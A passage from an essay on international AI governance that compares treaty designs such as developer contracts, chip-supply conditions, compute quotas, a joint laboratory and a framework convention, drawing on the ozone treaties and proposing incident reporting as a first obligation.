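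The Montreal Protocol had a softer rule, which let non-parties keep trading if they proved they met its limits. Certifying states could similarly accept a model from a non-member state if the developer had agreed by contract to the same audits. OpenAI could sign such a contract without waiting for the Senate to approve the treaty. The American government might object to foreign inspectors on its territory, though evaluators could run many of the tests over the internet.

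Contracts could start without the United States or China, and the EU already uses direct power over developers without them. Conditions attached to chips could start without China, but not without the United States. Compute quotas and a worldwide monopoly need both countries, because either could otherwise continue developing AI alone and gain an advantage while everyone else holds back.

A group of American allies could build Belfield's joint project without China, though Beijing would probably see it as an attempt to compete rather than a safety measure. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a related criticism of Dario Amodei. It finds his argument weakest on international security, where he repeatedly compares AI with nuclear weapons, which the United States limited by negotiating with its rival.

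### Which designs fit together

Belfield combines three of the designs. National laws put duties on developers, an agency certifies the laws, and a state without a certificate loses its supply of chips. The chip cutoff gives the agency a penalty it would otherwise lack, and the certificate gives chip suppliers a standard way to judge foreign regulators. Adding market limits would help with countries that make their own chips. The main risk is that the supplier states, above all the United States, would use the safety certificate for trade policy.

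Contracts would be a useful addition for developers in states that have not joined. Compute quotas fit better with a joint laboratory, because researchers who can no longer train large models elsewhere could do so there under supervision. But banning private frontier training would leave little reason to certify and audit private developers, so states would eventually have to choose between these approaches.

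States could start with a broad treaty and add detailed rules later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours this design, known as a framework convention, but with specific obligations from the start on matters where states already agree. States took a similar path on ozone, adopting a general convention in 1985 and then, two years later, the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on ozone-depleting substances.

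Incident reporting is the best candidate for the first specific duty. The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration both ask for it, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Reporting would reveal fewer secrets than an inspection and cost developers much less than a delay in training. States could add inspections once they had seen whether the reports were honest.
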